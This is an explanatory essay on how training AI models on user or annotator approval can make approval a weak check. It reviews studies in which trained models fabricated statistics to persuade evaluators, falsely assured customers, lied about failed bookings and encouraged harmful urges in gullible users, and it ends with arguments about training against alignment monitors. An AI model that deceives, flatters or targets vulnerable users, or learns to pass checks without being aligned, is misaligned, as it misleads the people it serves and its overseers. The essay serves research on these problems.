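The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited an answer that supports disempowerment, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. They collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another Claude model judged which ones supported disempowerment. They then used the preference model for best-of-N selection, increasing N.

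The share of disempowering answers hardly changed as the number of candidates grew. The preference model therefore neither favored such answers as strongly as the user ratings might have suggested nor reliably scored them lower. Averaged over these prompts, an answer that won the selection was about as likely to be disempowering as one picked at random, so a high score was almost useless for detecting the problem. The researchers built the prompts to be difficult, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Their grader was also noisy, sometimes classifying answers differently for no apparent reason.

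For one of the prompts, it is hard to say which answer misreads the user. An overwhelmed person with a report due that afternoon hasn't eaten and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer orders them to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other also suggests eating first but ends by asking what sounds more doable. The preference model gave the first answer 0.838 and the second −0.139, while the grader classed the first as supporting disempowerment. Yet the user had asked the assistant to decide, so the second answer may have misread the request by handing the decision back.

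## Experiments on whether approval training misleads the judge

Companies can't easily tell how many of the answers their users liked were wrong, because real conversations rarely have a known correct answer to check against. Researchers can instead use tasks with known answers, train a model on approval, and compare how well people spot its mistakes before and after the training.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether approval training misleads the judge. They measured separately whether an answer was correct, whether a human evaluator judged it correct, and how much reward it earned in training. If training raises approval much more than correctness, the evaluators may have become easier to fool.

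The reading task used passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model picked one of two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark, about 34 on average. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

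The researchers trained the reading model on two rewards. One imitated earlier human verdicts on arguments about such questions. The other was more general and came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests.

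| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. The figures in the last column also limit how strongly approval could indicate a correct answer. With the general reward, even if evaluators had approved every correct answer, they would have been 2.1 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one before training, and 1.4 times as likely afterwards.

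The evaluators' verdicts weren't used in training, so they were formally a held-out check, but they still got worse. This wasn't for lack of effort, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained reading model was better at inventing or selecting evidence. On a question about open-access publishing, it made up statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier model's program passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests but had an obvious mistake. The trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of those tests, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

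For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded for correctness. Those models became more accurate, and evaluators' false approvals rose much less.

### Questions that nobody could answer

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that flaws in the code may explain much of this result. During training on the reading task, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. When Chandna and colleagues checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, it judged them insufficient to settle the question in 88.6 percent of the training examples and 86.4 percent of the validation examples. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story.

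A model in this position can do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

They then fixed the version with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, changed the reward model's instructions, and had the language model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed close to 50 percent in the original experiment.

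To find out which repair mattered, they went back to the cut-off stories but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, and that decline was what they had set out to explain. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the decline, which also depended on the older model, the original instructions or both. A model whose accuracy stays at 50 percent can still become more persuasive, and only human evaluators could show whether this one did.

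Chandna and colleagues showed that approval training can make a model much more accurate, but they did not repeat the human study. The repaired model was still wrong 28 percent of the time, and nobody knows whether people could find those mistakes or would be more convinced by them than by the earlier model's.

The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the study had only ten programming evaluators, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

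Wen and colleagues replied in the version of Chandna and colleagues' critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said they had deliberately used flawed rewards to imitate flawed supervision, but had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so. They said the reward model wasn't given the story because real judges often have no time to check a long document. They defended the use of shortened stories by noting that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still face this problem. They still described the deception as unintended, but accepted that others might define "unintended" differently.

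The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened stories. Hurried judges are common, but a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally withhold the text from the model that has to answer. The original paper presents its method as standard RLHF and doesn't discuss either restriction, though the story is missing from an appendix table's list of the reward model's inputs.

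Both sides accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid annotators.

### What the model and the judge can find out

The dispute suggests that the effect of approval training depends on whether the language model and the reward model can determine the correct answer. In the original reading task, neither usually could, so training could improve little except persuasion. Once both could read the story, the language model could earn a higher reward by answering correctly, and its accuracy rose.

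The manager's report is different because the assistant had the forecast and the manager didn't. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in a simulated shop. The assistant sees a table of product features, while the customer sees only prices and asks for a product with a particular feature. The researchers compared a model before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction.

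When the cheapest product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed that the product had it 11.8 percent of the time before training and 67.9 percent afterwards. When the table didn't include this information, false assurances rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. More than 80 percent of the trained assistant's answers got the top rating, many more than before. The assistant's internal estimates of whether the feature was present suggest that it had become less committed to reporting those estimates accurately, not that it had become confused about the products. Before training, it was 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when it didn't, and afterwards only 1.4 times as likely.

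Liang and colleagues also looked at *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements, as the manager did in the one-sided report. A customer who later checked each sentence for accuracy would not have caught it. Before training, paltering and unsupported claims did similar damage to customers' choices. After training, the estimated damage from paltering had nearly doubled, making it the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language in the study.

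### Paid annotators and users

Companies that use RLHF often pay annotators to judge answers to other people's requests, whereas users judge answers to their own. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. It learns much more about a user from their conversation, so it can adapt to that person's weaknesses. Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues, which stresses the same difference.

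Annotators have their own disadvantage when the error is a misread goal. The manager knows what the report was for, but an annotator has to infer it from the request and may make the same mistake as the assistant. An annotator who read the manager's warm messages might have concluded that the manager wanted the project defended. Although users approve some misreadings because they like what they read, annotators may therefore approve others that the user would reject at once.

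In a small study of chatbots in production, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but reacted to the final, concrete answer. A reward model trained on those clicks favoured long answers over clarifying questions, so training a chatbot with it would discourage those questions, which are a good way to avoid misreading requests. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team did not train directly on these signals and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

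*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) looked for a better feedback signal and chose heart reactions. Users gave them sparingly, but the whole service produced enough to train on. Hearts were also unambiguous and correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users came back. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that this work reported a gain in live use, along with pressure towards reward hacking that developers had to balance against helpfulness and safety. A heart is probably better evidence of lasting satisfaction than a thumbs-up, but both miss errors that users never discover.

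### Models that single out the easiest users to please

Williams and colleagues tested the dangers of user feedback with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. The conversations covered four situations:

- a user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge
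- a user asks for a booking that fails without their knowledge
- a user wonders whether to try something harmful
- a user asks a political question that reveals their opinion

When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users' harmful urges, hid the drawbacks of risky choices, and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking task, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded or tried to talk them out of booking.

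Not everyone would approve of a therapist who encourages drug use, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users susceptible and described them in the background information as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The result did not depend on telling the model that these users were gullible.

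This kind of targeting is hard to find by sampling. A tester who picked 50 users at random would have about a 36 percent chance of picking none of the susceptible 2 percent. It is also hard to find with standard tests. Even models trained with only susceptible users often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and with 2 percent susceptible the difference disappeared. Mixing conventional safety data into the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Although filtering with an AI judge worked better in some settings, in the booking task the model stopped lying but still steered users away from booking.

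Williams and colleagues did not test on real users, citing cost and ethics. Their experiment shows what a model can learn if a small group of users rewards harmful answers, but not how large that group is in practice. They acknowledge that the feedback in the advice task was unrealistic, because simulated users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience.

### Pleasing users whose goals are hidden

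A model can treat some users differently only if it can tell which ones they are. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns when it can't tell. They trained a small Qwen model on conversations with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They based the reward on the user's emotional state at the end of each conversation. They varied the share of users who wanted this validation from 0 to 50 percent and kept the rest of the training the same.

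They then gave each model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had found half of the posters at fault. Before training, the model told about 34 percent of the at-fault posters that they were in the right, without mentioning any fault. Training without validation-seekers left this figure about the same. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points, including for posters who had never asked for reassurance.

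Asking for honesty hardly helped. In the models trained with a quarter or half validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by about 13 points on average, and by about 11 points when the post ended with a request such as "Please be honest with me".

The models endorsed posters more readily whether or not they were at fault, as if they had lowered their standard for everyone. They did not get worse at telling who was at fault, but their endorsement became weaker evidence that a poster was not at fault. At the start they endorsed 61 percent of posters who were not at fault and 34 percent of those who were, a ratio of 1.8. If the rate for posters at fault rises to 47 percent and the models' ability to tell the groups apart stays the same, the rate for the others rises to about 73 percent and the ratio falls to about 1.6.

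When the researchers told the model each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It endorsed at least 96 percent of users seeking validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault users who weren't seeking validation.

They also replaced the user's reaction with a rating from another AI model that was given the whole conversation but not the user's goal. Making half the users validation-seekers, rather than none, still raised endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty, by 13 points instead of the 17 with user reactions. The rating probably reflected the same preference because the conversation showed how pleased the user seemed, so an outside judge who reads the user's thanks is not fully independent of the user's approval.

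The Qwen models' endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points after training, but their scores on a standard sycophancy benchmark stayed within about 4 points of the original models' scores. The training used simulated users and mainly one family of models. Five of six publicly released models trained for empathy showed a similar rise in endorsement, but they differ from their starting models in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues had predicted the rise for two of these models, and it appeared clearly in only one.

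### Agreement that does not come from approval training

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of sycophancy in data, training and deployment. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. This restriction matters because people often prefer an agreeable answer when the user is right.

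In three collections of human preferences, people chose the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points among crowdworkers who imagined they had written the requests, 8.6 among Chatbot Arena's users, and 1.5 among annotators recruited across five countries to represent diverse values. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's users and 3.4 among the crowdworkers, while the diverse annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The large gap among Chatbot Arena's users fits the worry that people favor agreeable answers when they rate responses to their own prompts, though differences in the collections' questions and answers could also contribute to it.

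The researchers then trained a small Llama model on ratings from an AI judge. Another model wrote the judge's criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of these criteria rewarded agreement, such as the social harmony criteria, which favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. Models trained to promote the 20 selected values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on the opposite criteria and 37.9 percent with a neutral judge. The researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

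The largest effect came from placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before their message, without any training. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, this raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases from 0.3 to 21.4 points. Another person's profile made little difference. A company whose assistant becomes more agreeable therefore can't assume that training on ratings is the cause, since the assistant may have more information about its users. The study used invented profiles and test messages, so these figures don't show how often real assistants behave this way.

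### False answers and misread goals

Most of these experiments don't test for misread goals. Wen and colleagues tested for false answers, since everyone knew that the goal was a correct answer or a working program. In Liang and colleagues' study, customers said which feature they wanted, and the assistant misreported whether a product had it. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, the user plainly requested an outcome and the model lied about it. In their therapy conversations, the model gave users encouragement that they wanted but that could harm them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured whether models agreed with claims they should have challenged.

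Zhang and colleagues come closest. A poster who asks for the truth and gets reassurance has received the wrong kind of help, much like the manager. But the request states the goal explicitly, so the model may have understood it and still leaned towards reassurance.

A direct test would need a record of what each principal wanted. Researchers could recruit people with real decisions to make. Before seeing any result, the participants would privately write down what the work was for and what would make it useless. They would then brief the assistant in their own words and rate what it produced. The files would have to contain enough clues to work out the goal, or the assistant would have to be able to ask. Otherwise the test would have the same problem as the shortened stories.

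The researchers would train one copy of the assistant on the principals' ratings and another on verdicts from people who had read the private notes and the files. At several points during training, separate reviewers would compare each result with the private note and decide whether the assistant had read the goal correctly. The reviewers would not know which copy had produced the result, and neither copy would train on their verdicts. The researchers would show principals any misreading the reviewers found and ask whether they still approved of the result. This would help separate real misreadings from cases where the principal had no settled goal.

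The number of misreadings would show whether the assistant was improving. Comparing approval rates after correct and incorrect readings would show whether approval still helped to detect its mistakes. If the assistant misread one request in ten, 1,000 tasks would yield about 100 misreadings, enough to estimate the share of misreadings that principals approved, to within about 10 percentage points. If the argument is right, the likelihood ratio (the approval rate after correct readings divided by the rate after misreadings) will fall towards 1 in the copy trained on ratings, even if that copy makes fewer mistakes overall. If principals kept rejecting the remaining misreadings as often as at the start, the argument would be wrong about that kind of work.

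It would be easier to start with Zhang and colleagues' simulated users, because the researchers already know each user's private goal. They could compare every reply with that goal instead of with a verdict on who was at fault. The result would depend on how realistically the simulated users approve of things they did not want.

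## Approval and audits in firms, schools and universities

Firms, schools and universities also reward people for work that somebody approves of, and use the same approval to judge how well things are going. Economists have modelled how this affects the information a manager receives. Education researchers have measured its effects with random assignment and independent tests, which the studies of deployed assistants lacked.

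### Workers who guess what the manager thinks

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast considers a firm that wants a worker to find something out, such as the likely demand for a product. The firm can't see how hard the worker tries, and nobody knows the right answer yet. But the manager has independently formed an opinion, and a worker who does the research will usually come closer to it than one who makes up a number. The firm therefore pays more when the worker's report agrees with the manager's opinion. However, the worker has some idea of that opinion and can earn the bonus by repeating it.

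A simplified version with invented figures shows what the manager loses. Suppose the manager's opinion and the worker's research each typically miss actual demand by 100 units, with unrelated errors. The worker's guess at the manager's opinion also typically misses that opinion by 100. The research points to demand of 700, and the worker guesses that the manager expects 1,000. The worker can get closest to the manager's opinion by giving the guess twice as much weight as the research, and so reports 900 instead of 700.

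The manager may know that workers shade their reports toward their guess of the manager's opinion and still be unable to undo it. A report of 900 could come from research that gave 700 and a guess of 1,000, or from research and a guess that were both 900. Without a report, the manager's estimate would typically be off by 100 units. An honest report would cut this error to 71, but the shaded report cuts it only to 91, even if the manager corrects for shading as well as possible. If the worker knew the manager's opinion exactly, the report would repeat it and the manager would learn nothing.

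A worker on a flat salary gains nothing by shading the report, but has less reason to do the research. Suppose the research becomes less accurate and is typically off by 200 units. If the worker reports it honestly, the manager's error falls to 89, slightly better than with the bonus, and the firm doesn't have to pay the bonus. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. This conclusion doesn't depend on workers disliking risk, which is a common explanation in economics for weak incentives. Prendergast also expects the problem to lead firms to leave more decisions to people at the top.

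The model explains why a principal can't simply discount an assistant's tendency to please, and it predicts that the damage depends on how much the assistant knows about the principal's opinion. The manager in the report example gave the assistant strong evidence of that opinion by praising the project in earlier messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI models agreed more when they had a profile of the user, which fits this prediction, though no training was involved.

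Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that what they call an integrity contract can avoid the trade-off by making the worker both try hard and tell the truth. In the example above, the firm could ask the worker for both the result of the research and a guess at the manager's opinion. It would combine the two figures itself and pay the worker more the closer the combination came to the manager's opinion. The worker would then have no reason to misreport either figure, but the firm would have to know how accurate each one was.

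According to Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, employees competing for a prize can become yes men, and the best response may be to remove the prize or make it larger than would otherwise be efficient. Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, find that an adviser paid to do research wants to overstate the findings when a project is expensive and understate them when it is cheap. The principal therefore commits to ignoring extreme recommendations about expensive projects and mild ones about cheap projects.

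All these workers know what they found, whereas an assistant that misreads a goal may be sincere. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who is more like a well-meaning assistant. The adviser wants almost the same things as the principal, but cares less about the value of rejecting every project. To avoid a rejection, the adviser sometimes recommends a project that looks better, even when another would be better for both of them.

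In *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, Block (2001) objects that the market disciplines private firms, because those that rely on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Profit is a check that doesn't depend on the manager's opinion. But it combines the results of thousands of decisions, so the manager couldn't tell from a loss which reports to distrust.

### Student ratings and later courses

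Many universities use students' approval ratings of their teachers to decide promotions. Researchers usually struggle to tell what these ratings measure, because students choose their courses and professors set their own exams. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided both problems by studying introductory calculus at the US Air Force Academy.

The academy's registrar assigns students to professors at random, after spreading women and male athletes evenly across classes. All calculus professors use the same syllabus and exam, and each marks one question for every student. All students, including humanities majors, must then take further courses that build on calculus, including several in engineering. Carrell and West estimated how much better or worse than expected each calculus professor's students did in calculus and in these later courses. They then compared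 the estimates with the professor's average ratings.

Students of higher-rated professors did better in calculus but worse in later courses. A one-point higher rating was associated with calculus results 0.49 to 0.70 standard deviations higher, depending on the question students answered, and later results 0.39 to 0.59 standard deviations lower. (These are standard deviations of the differences between professors.) The pattern held even when students rated how much they had learned. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in ratings and seventh in calculus results.

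The later courses work as a held-out check because the calculus professors had little influence over them. The professors saw the calculus exam in advance and could spend class time on what it covered, but their students' results in the later courses depended on other exams. The students had also rated their calculus professors before taking those courses.

The rankings can be used to estimate roughly how informative a good rating is. Professors' rank by rating had a correlation of 0.36 with their rank by current results and −0.31 with their rank by later results. If the underlying scores follow bell curves, a professor with above-average current calculus results is about 1.6 times as likely to get an above-average rating as one with below-average results. For later results the ratio is about 0.65, so a good rating is mild evidence of worse teaching.

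A professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's scores by only about 5 percent of the standard deviation among students, whether in calculus or in later courses. The ratings result may hold only for calculus. In an earlier version of the paper that covered all subjects, Carrell and West found only that ratings predicted later results poorly.

The researchers could only speculate about the cause. Students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus but better afterwards, perhaps because newer professors kept closely to the tested material while experienced ones taught more broadly. A professor who kept to the exam might sincerely have thought this was what students needed. But the later results may also partly reflect extra effort by students who were disappointed with their calculus grades. The study shows what ratings miss, but it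 doesn't show that pursuing ratings caused the pattern, because it doesn't compare professors before and after ratings affected their careers.

### Auditing a high-stakes test

School tests provide evidence of what happens over time when a measure becomes a target. Texas introduced its state test in full in 1994. Pupils had to pass it to graduate, and the results affected teachers' appraisals and sometimes their pay. Officials also treated rising scores as proof that schools were improving, so they used the same test as an incentive and as a check on whether the incentive was working.

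The RAND study *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) checked these gains against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no rewards or penalties. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, outsiders usually administer the test, and it produces no scores for individual schools. Schools therefore have little reason to prepare for it.

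Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations among white pupils and 0.15 among pupils of colour, similar to the national gains. On the state test, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, more than they did nationally, but the gains on the state test were larger still.

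Pupils in Texas had therefore improved on average, but the state test understated how far black pupils were behind white pupils. On NAEP, white fourth-graders led black fourth-graders in reading by a full standard deviation in 1998, slightly more than in 1994. On the state test the gap was about half as large and had shrunk considerably.

Klein and colleagues did not establish why the tests disagreed. They thought it plausible that schools were spending a great deal of time on the particular kinds of question in the state test, which changed little from year to year. Other explanations are possible:

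- *Different content.* The state test followed Texas's own curriculum, so pupils may have learned things that NAEP didn't cover. The researchers did not compare the tests' content in detail, but doubted that reading could mean something so different in Texas.
- *Different motivation.* Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count. This would lower their NAEP scores in every year, so it should have little effect on the gains.
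- *A test that was too easy.* Some pupils may have reached the top of the state test's scale. That could have narrowed the gap between groups artificially, but it would have made the state's gains look smaller, not larger.
- *Changes in who took the test.* Texas increasingly excluded pupils with disabilities and held more pupils back. Both changes would inflate the gains on NAEP, so the real improvement may have been even smaller.

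Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasts the study with another RAND report from the same year, which had praised Texas's gains on NAEP. That report compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, so even a test without stakes can support different conclusions, depending on the comparison.

Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. They calculated the correlation between pairs of tests, first across individual pupils and then across school averages. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

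| Tests compared | Across pupils | Across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mathematics and independent science experiments | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| State mathematics and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| State mathematics and independent mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Averages from different tests usually agree better than individual scores because chance errors cancel out, and this happened with the two independent tests. The state mathematics test could still help identify pupils who were good at mathematics, but it was useless for identifying schools that were. This may be because the pressure fell on schools, some of which may have raised all their pupils' scores through test preparation. Twenty schools from one part of Texas are too few to settle this, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

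Kentucky had seen a similar disagreement a few years earlier. Education Week (1994) reported that the share of fourth-graders rated proficient in reading on the state test had risen from 7 to 12 percent in a year, and that the state's education commissioner called this a clear sign that its reforms were working. Daniel Koretz, who studied the test at RAND, later pointed out that fourth-grade reading scores had risen sharply on it between 1992 and 1994 while falling slightly on NAEP. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers credited the early gains in their own schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

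Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, but the gain came into doubt because the state had excluded more pupils from the later test. Lauress Wise adjusted for this by using the excluded pupils' results on the state test to estimate how they would have done on NAEP. According to *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999), the adjusted gain was statistically significant and as large as first reported. The adjustment relied on the state test, which NAEP was meant to audit, but a test with inflated average gains can still help distinguish stronger pupils from weaker ones.

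### Where people and AI systems differ

Workers, professors and teachers have goals before anyone rates them. The worker who reports 900 wants the bonus but knows the research showed 700. If the firm drops the bonus, the worker can report 700 the next day. But ratings help form an AI's dispositions, so a developer who stops using them does not undo what the AI has already learned. Prendergast's remedy of weaker incentives would therefore have to be applied before or during training.

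People's existing goals can also protect them from the pressure of ratings. A teacher who cares about reading may keep assigning whole books even if short passages would raise test scores more. Language models also have tendencies before anyone trains them on approval, such as the sycophancy that Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured, but further training can change those tendencies directly.

AI training can also involve much more optimization. The professors in Carrell and West's data taught an average of about seven classes each, and the Texas comparison covers four years of testing. A developer can retrain an AI thousands of times, using far more ratings than a professor receives in a career. A small bias in the ratings that barely changes how a professor teaches could therefore have a much larger effect on an AI. The size of that effect can't be predicted from the figures for schools and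 universities.

Developers can also run experiments that no firm could run on its staff, because a worker can't forget a manager's opinion of a project and do the research again. For example, developers can give two identical copies of an assistant the same files and request, tell only one that the manager likes the project, and compare their reports.

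## Why a check kept out of training stays informative, and how reuse weakens it

Suppose developers run that comparison and find that the assistant slants its reports towards what it thinks the manager believes. They can penalize the slanting and keep training the same assistant, or discard it and train another by a different method. Both responses use the comparison to get a better assistant, but how much developers can still learn from the comparison afterwards depends greatly on which they choose.

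### Discarding failures or penalizing them

Matt MacDermott explained the difference in March 2025 with an invented example, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells. In it, a developer has a list of ideas for training an AI, and one idea in ten produces an aligned model, meaning one that tries to do what people want. The developer also has a test that passes 90 percent of aligned models but only 10 percent of misaligned ones.

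If the developer tried 100 ideas, 10 would produce aligned models, of which 9 would pass the check. The other 90 would produce misaligned models, of which 9 would also pass. Half of the 18 passing models would therefore be aligned. A developer who tries ideas at random and releases the first model that passes has a 50 percent chance of releasing an aligned model, after an average of 5.6 training runs.

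The developer could instead penalize failing the test during training. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change to the parameters of a failing misaligned model would make it pass. If training makes that change every time, all 100 models pass but only 10 are aligned, so passing is no evidence of alignment.

The 50 percent follows from Bayes' rule, because discarding one model doesn't affect how the next one turns out. The 10 percent is a guess about gradient descent, the procedure that improves a model's score by adjusting its parameters in small steps. MacDermott thinks this outcome is likely but not certain. The penalty might also align some of the 81 misaligned models that fail the test. If it aligned 40 of them, half of the 100 models would be aligned, the same share as with discarding. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, training turned two thirds of the displeasing misreadings into correct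 readings. At that rate, 64 of the 100 models would be aligned, which is better than discarding. But all 100 models pass in each of these cases, so the developer can't tell from the test which one is real.

The fact that failing models lie close to passing ones doesn't settle the matter either. A small penalty for failing changes little if the rest of training already strongly favors failing models or passing ones. It matters most when the rest of training favors neither by much, and the result then depends on whether training can more easily reach an aligned model or a misaligned one that passes.

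Keeping a weak test out of training doesn't make it a good one. MacDermott accepts that if 1 percent of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, discarding the failures raises the chance of an aligned model only to 2 percent. Several weak tests can make up for this if their errors are independent. Seven such tests would multiply the odds by 128, giving a model that passed them all a 56 percent chance of being aligned. If the same models passed each test, the chance would stay at 2 percent.

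### When training on the check pays

A published reply to MacDermott points out that Bayes' rule applies however the developer trained the model:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds of alignment before the test × likelihood ratio of a pass

Training on the check can change both the odds before the test and the likelihood ratio. It helps if it improves the odds by more than it lowers the ratio. The first row of this table is MacDermott's example, and the figures in the other two are invented to show one case where this training helps and one where it doesn't.

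| | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Likelihood ratio | Aligned among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check kept out of training | 10% | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training on it helps | 40% | 90% | 30% | 3 | 67% |
| Training on it hurts | 20% | 90% | 45% | 2 | 33% |

In the second row, training on the check quadruples the share of aligned models. The odds that a model is aligned are 2 to 3 before the test, and a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 2 to 1. In the third row, training only doubles the share of aligned models. The odds start at 1 to 4, and a likelihood ratio of 2 raises them to 1 to 2. This is a worse result than not training on the check.

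A developer would struggle to tell these two cases apart, because in both of them 54 percent of models pass, three times as many as before. Both kinds of training also produce more aligned models than the original method. But after discarding the failures, the developer is better off only if training quadrupled the share of aligned models.

Whether to train on the check also depends on the company's budget. A company that can afford only one training run, and will release the model whether or not it passes, should care only about the share of models that are aligned before the test, so it does better to train on the check. A company that can afford to discard several models has more reason to keep the check out of training.

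A check that is hard to fool early in training, when the model is still weak, may become easy to fool later. Using it early could still steer the model towards lasting good habits, even if the check is worthless by the end. A badly chosen check does harm at any stage. If developers reward a model for confessing few mistakes, an honest model with minor faults scores worse than one that never admits any. The likelihood ratio then falls below 1, which makes passing the check a reason to suspect the model.

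### Training ideas that fail together

In MacDermott's calculation, each training idea has an independent one-in-ten chance of working. But the researchers who propose these ideas read each other's work, and developers apply the ideas to similar models trained on similar text. If one idea fails, the others are probably less likely to work than they seemed.

In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every idea on the list works and a 90 percent chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50 percent. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10 percent, because the failure was strong evidence that none of the ideas works. If the first two fail and the third passes, the chance is about 1 percent. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes will release an aligned model 10 percent of the time, the same as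 with no test.

Discarding failures therefore helps only when some of the ideas work and others don't, and even then the number of failures before the first pass is part of the evidence. A developer who reports only that the released model passed leaves out that number, which is the most important figure. The reply to MacDermott recommends instead running a good check on cheap trial models, learning which ideas produce failures, and dropping those ideas before the expensive run.

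### The dispute over which measures to train on

Developers have many measures of good behaviour, and researchers disagree about which of them should ever become training signals. The usual argument for caution is Yudkowsky's item 27, that optimizing against a detector partly produces thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this argument into a rule in 2025, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes. Under the rule, developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on any technique for analysing that method. He calls breaking this rule "the Most Forbidden Technique", because developers use that analysis to find out whether a model is misbehaving.

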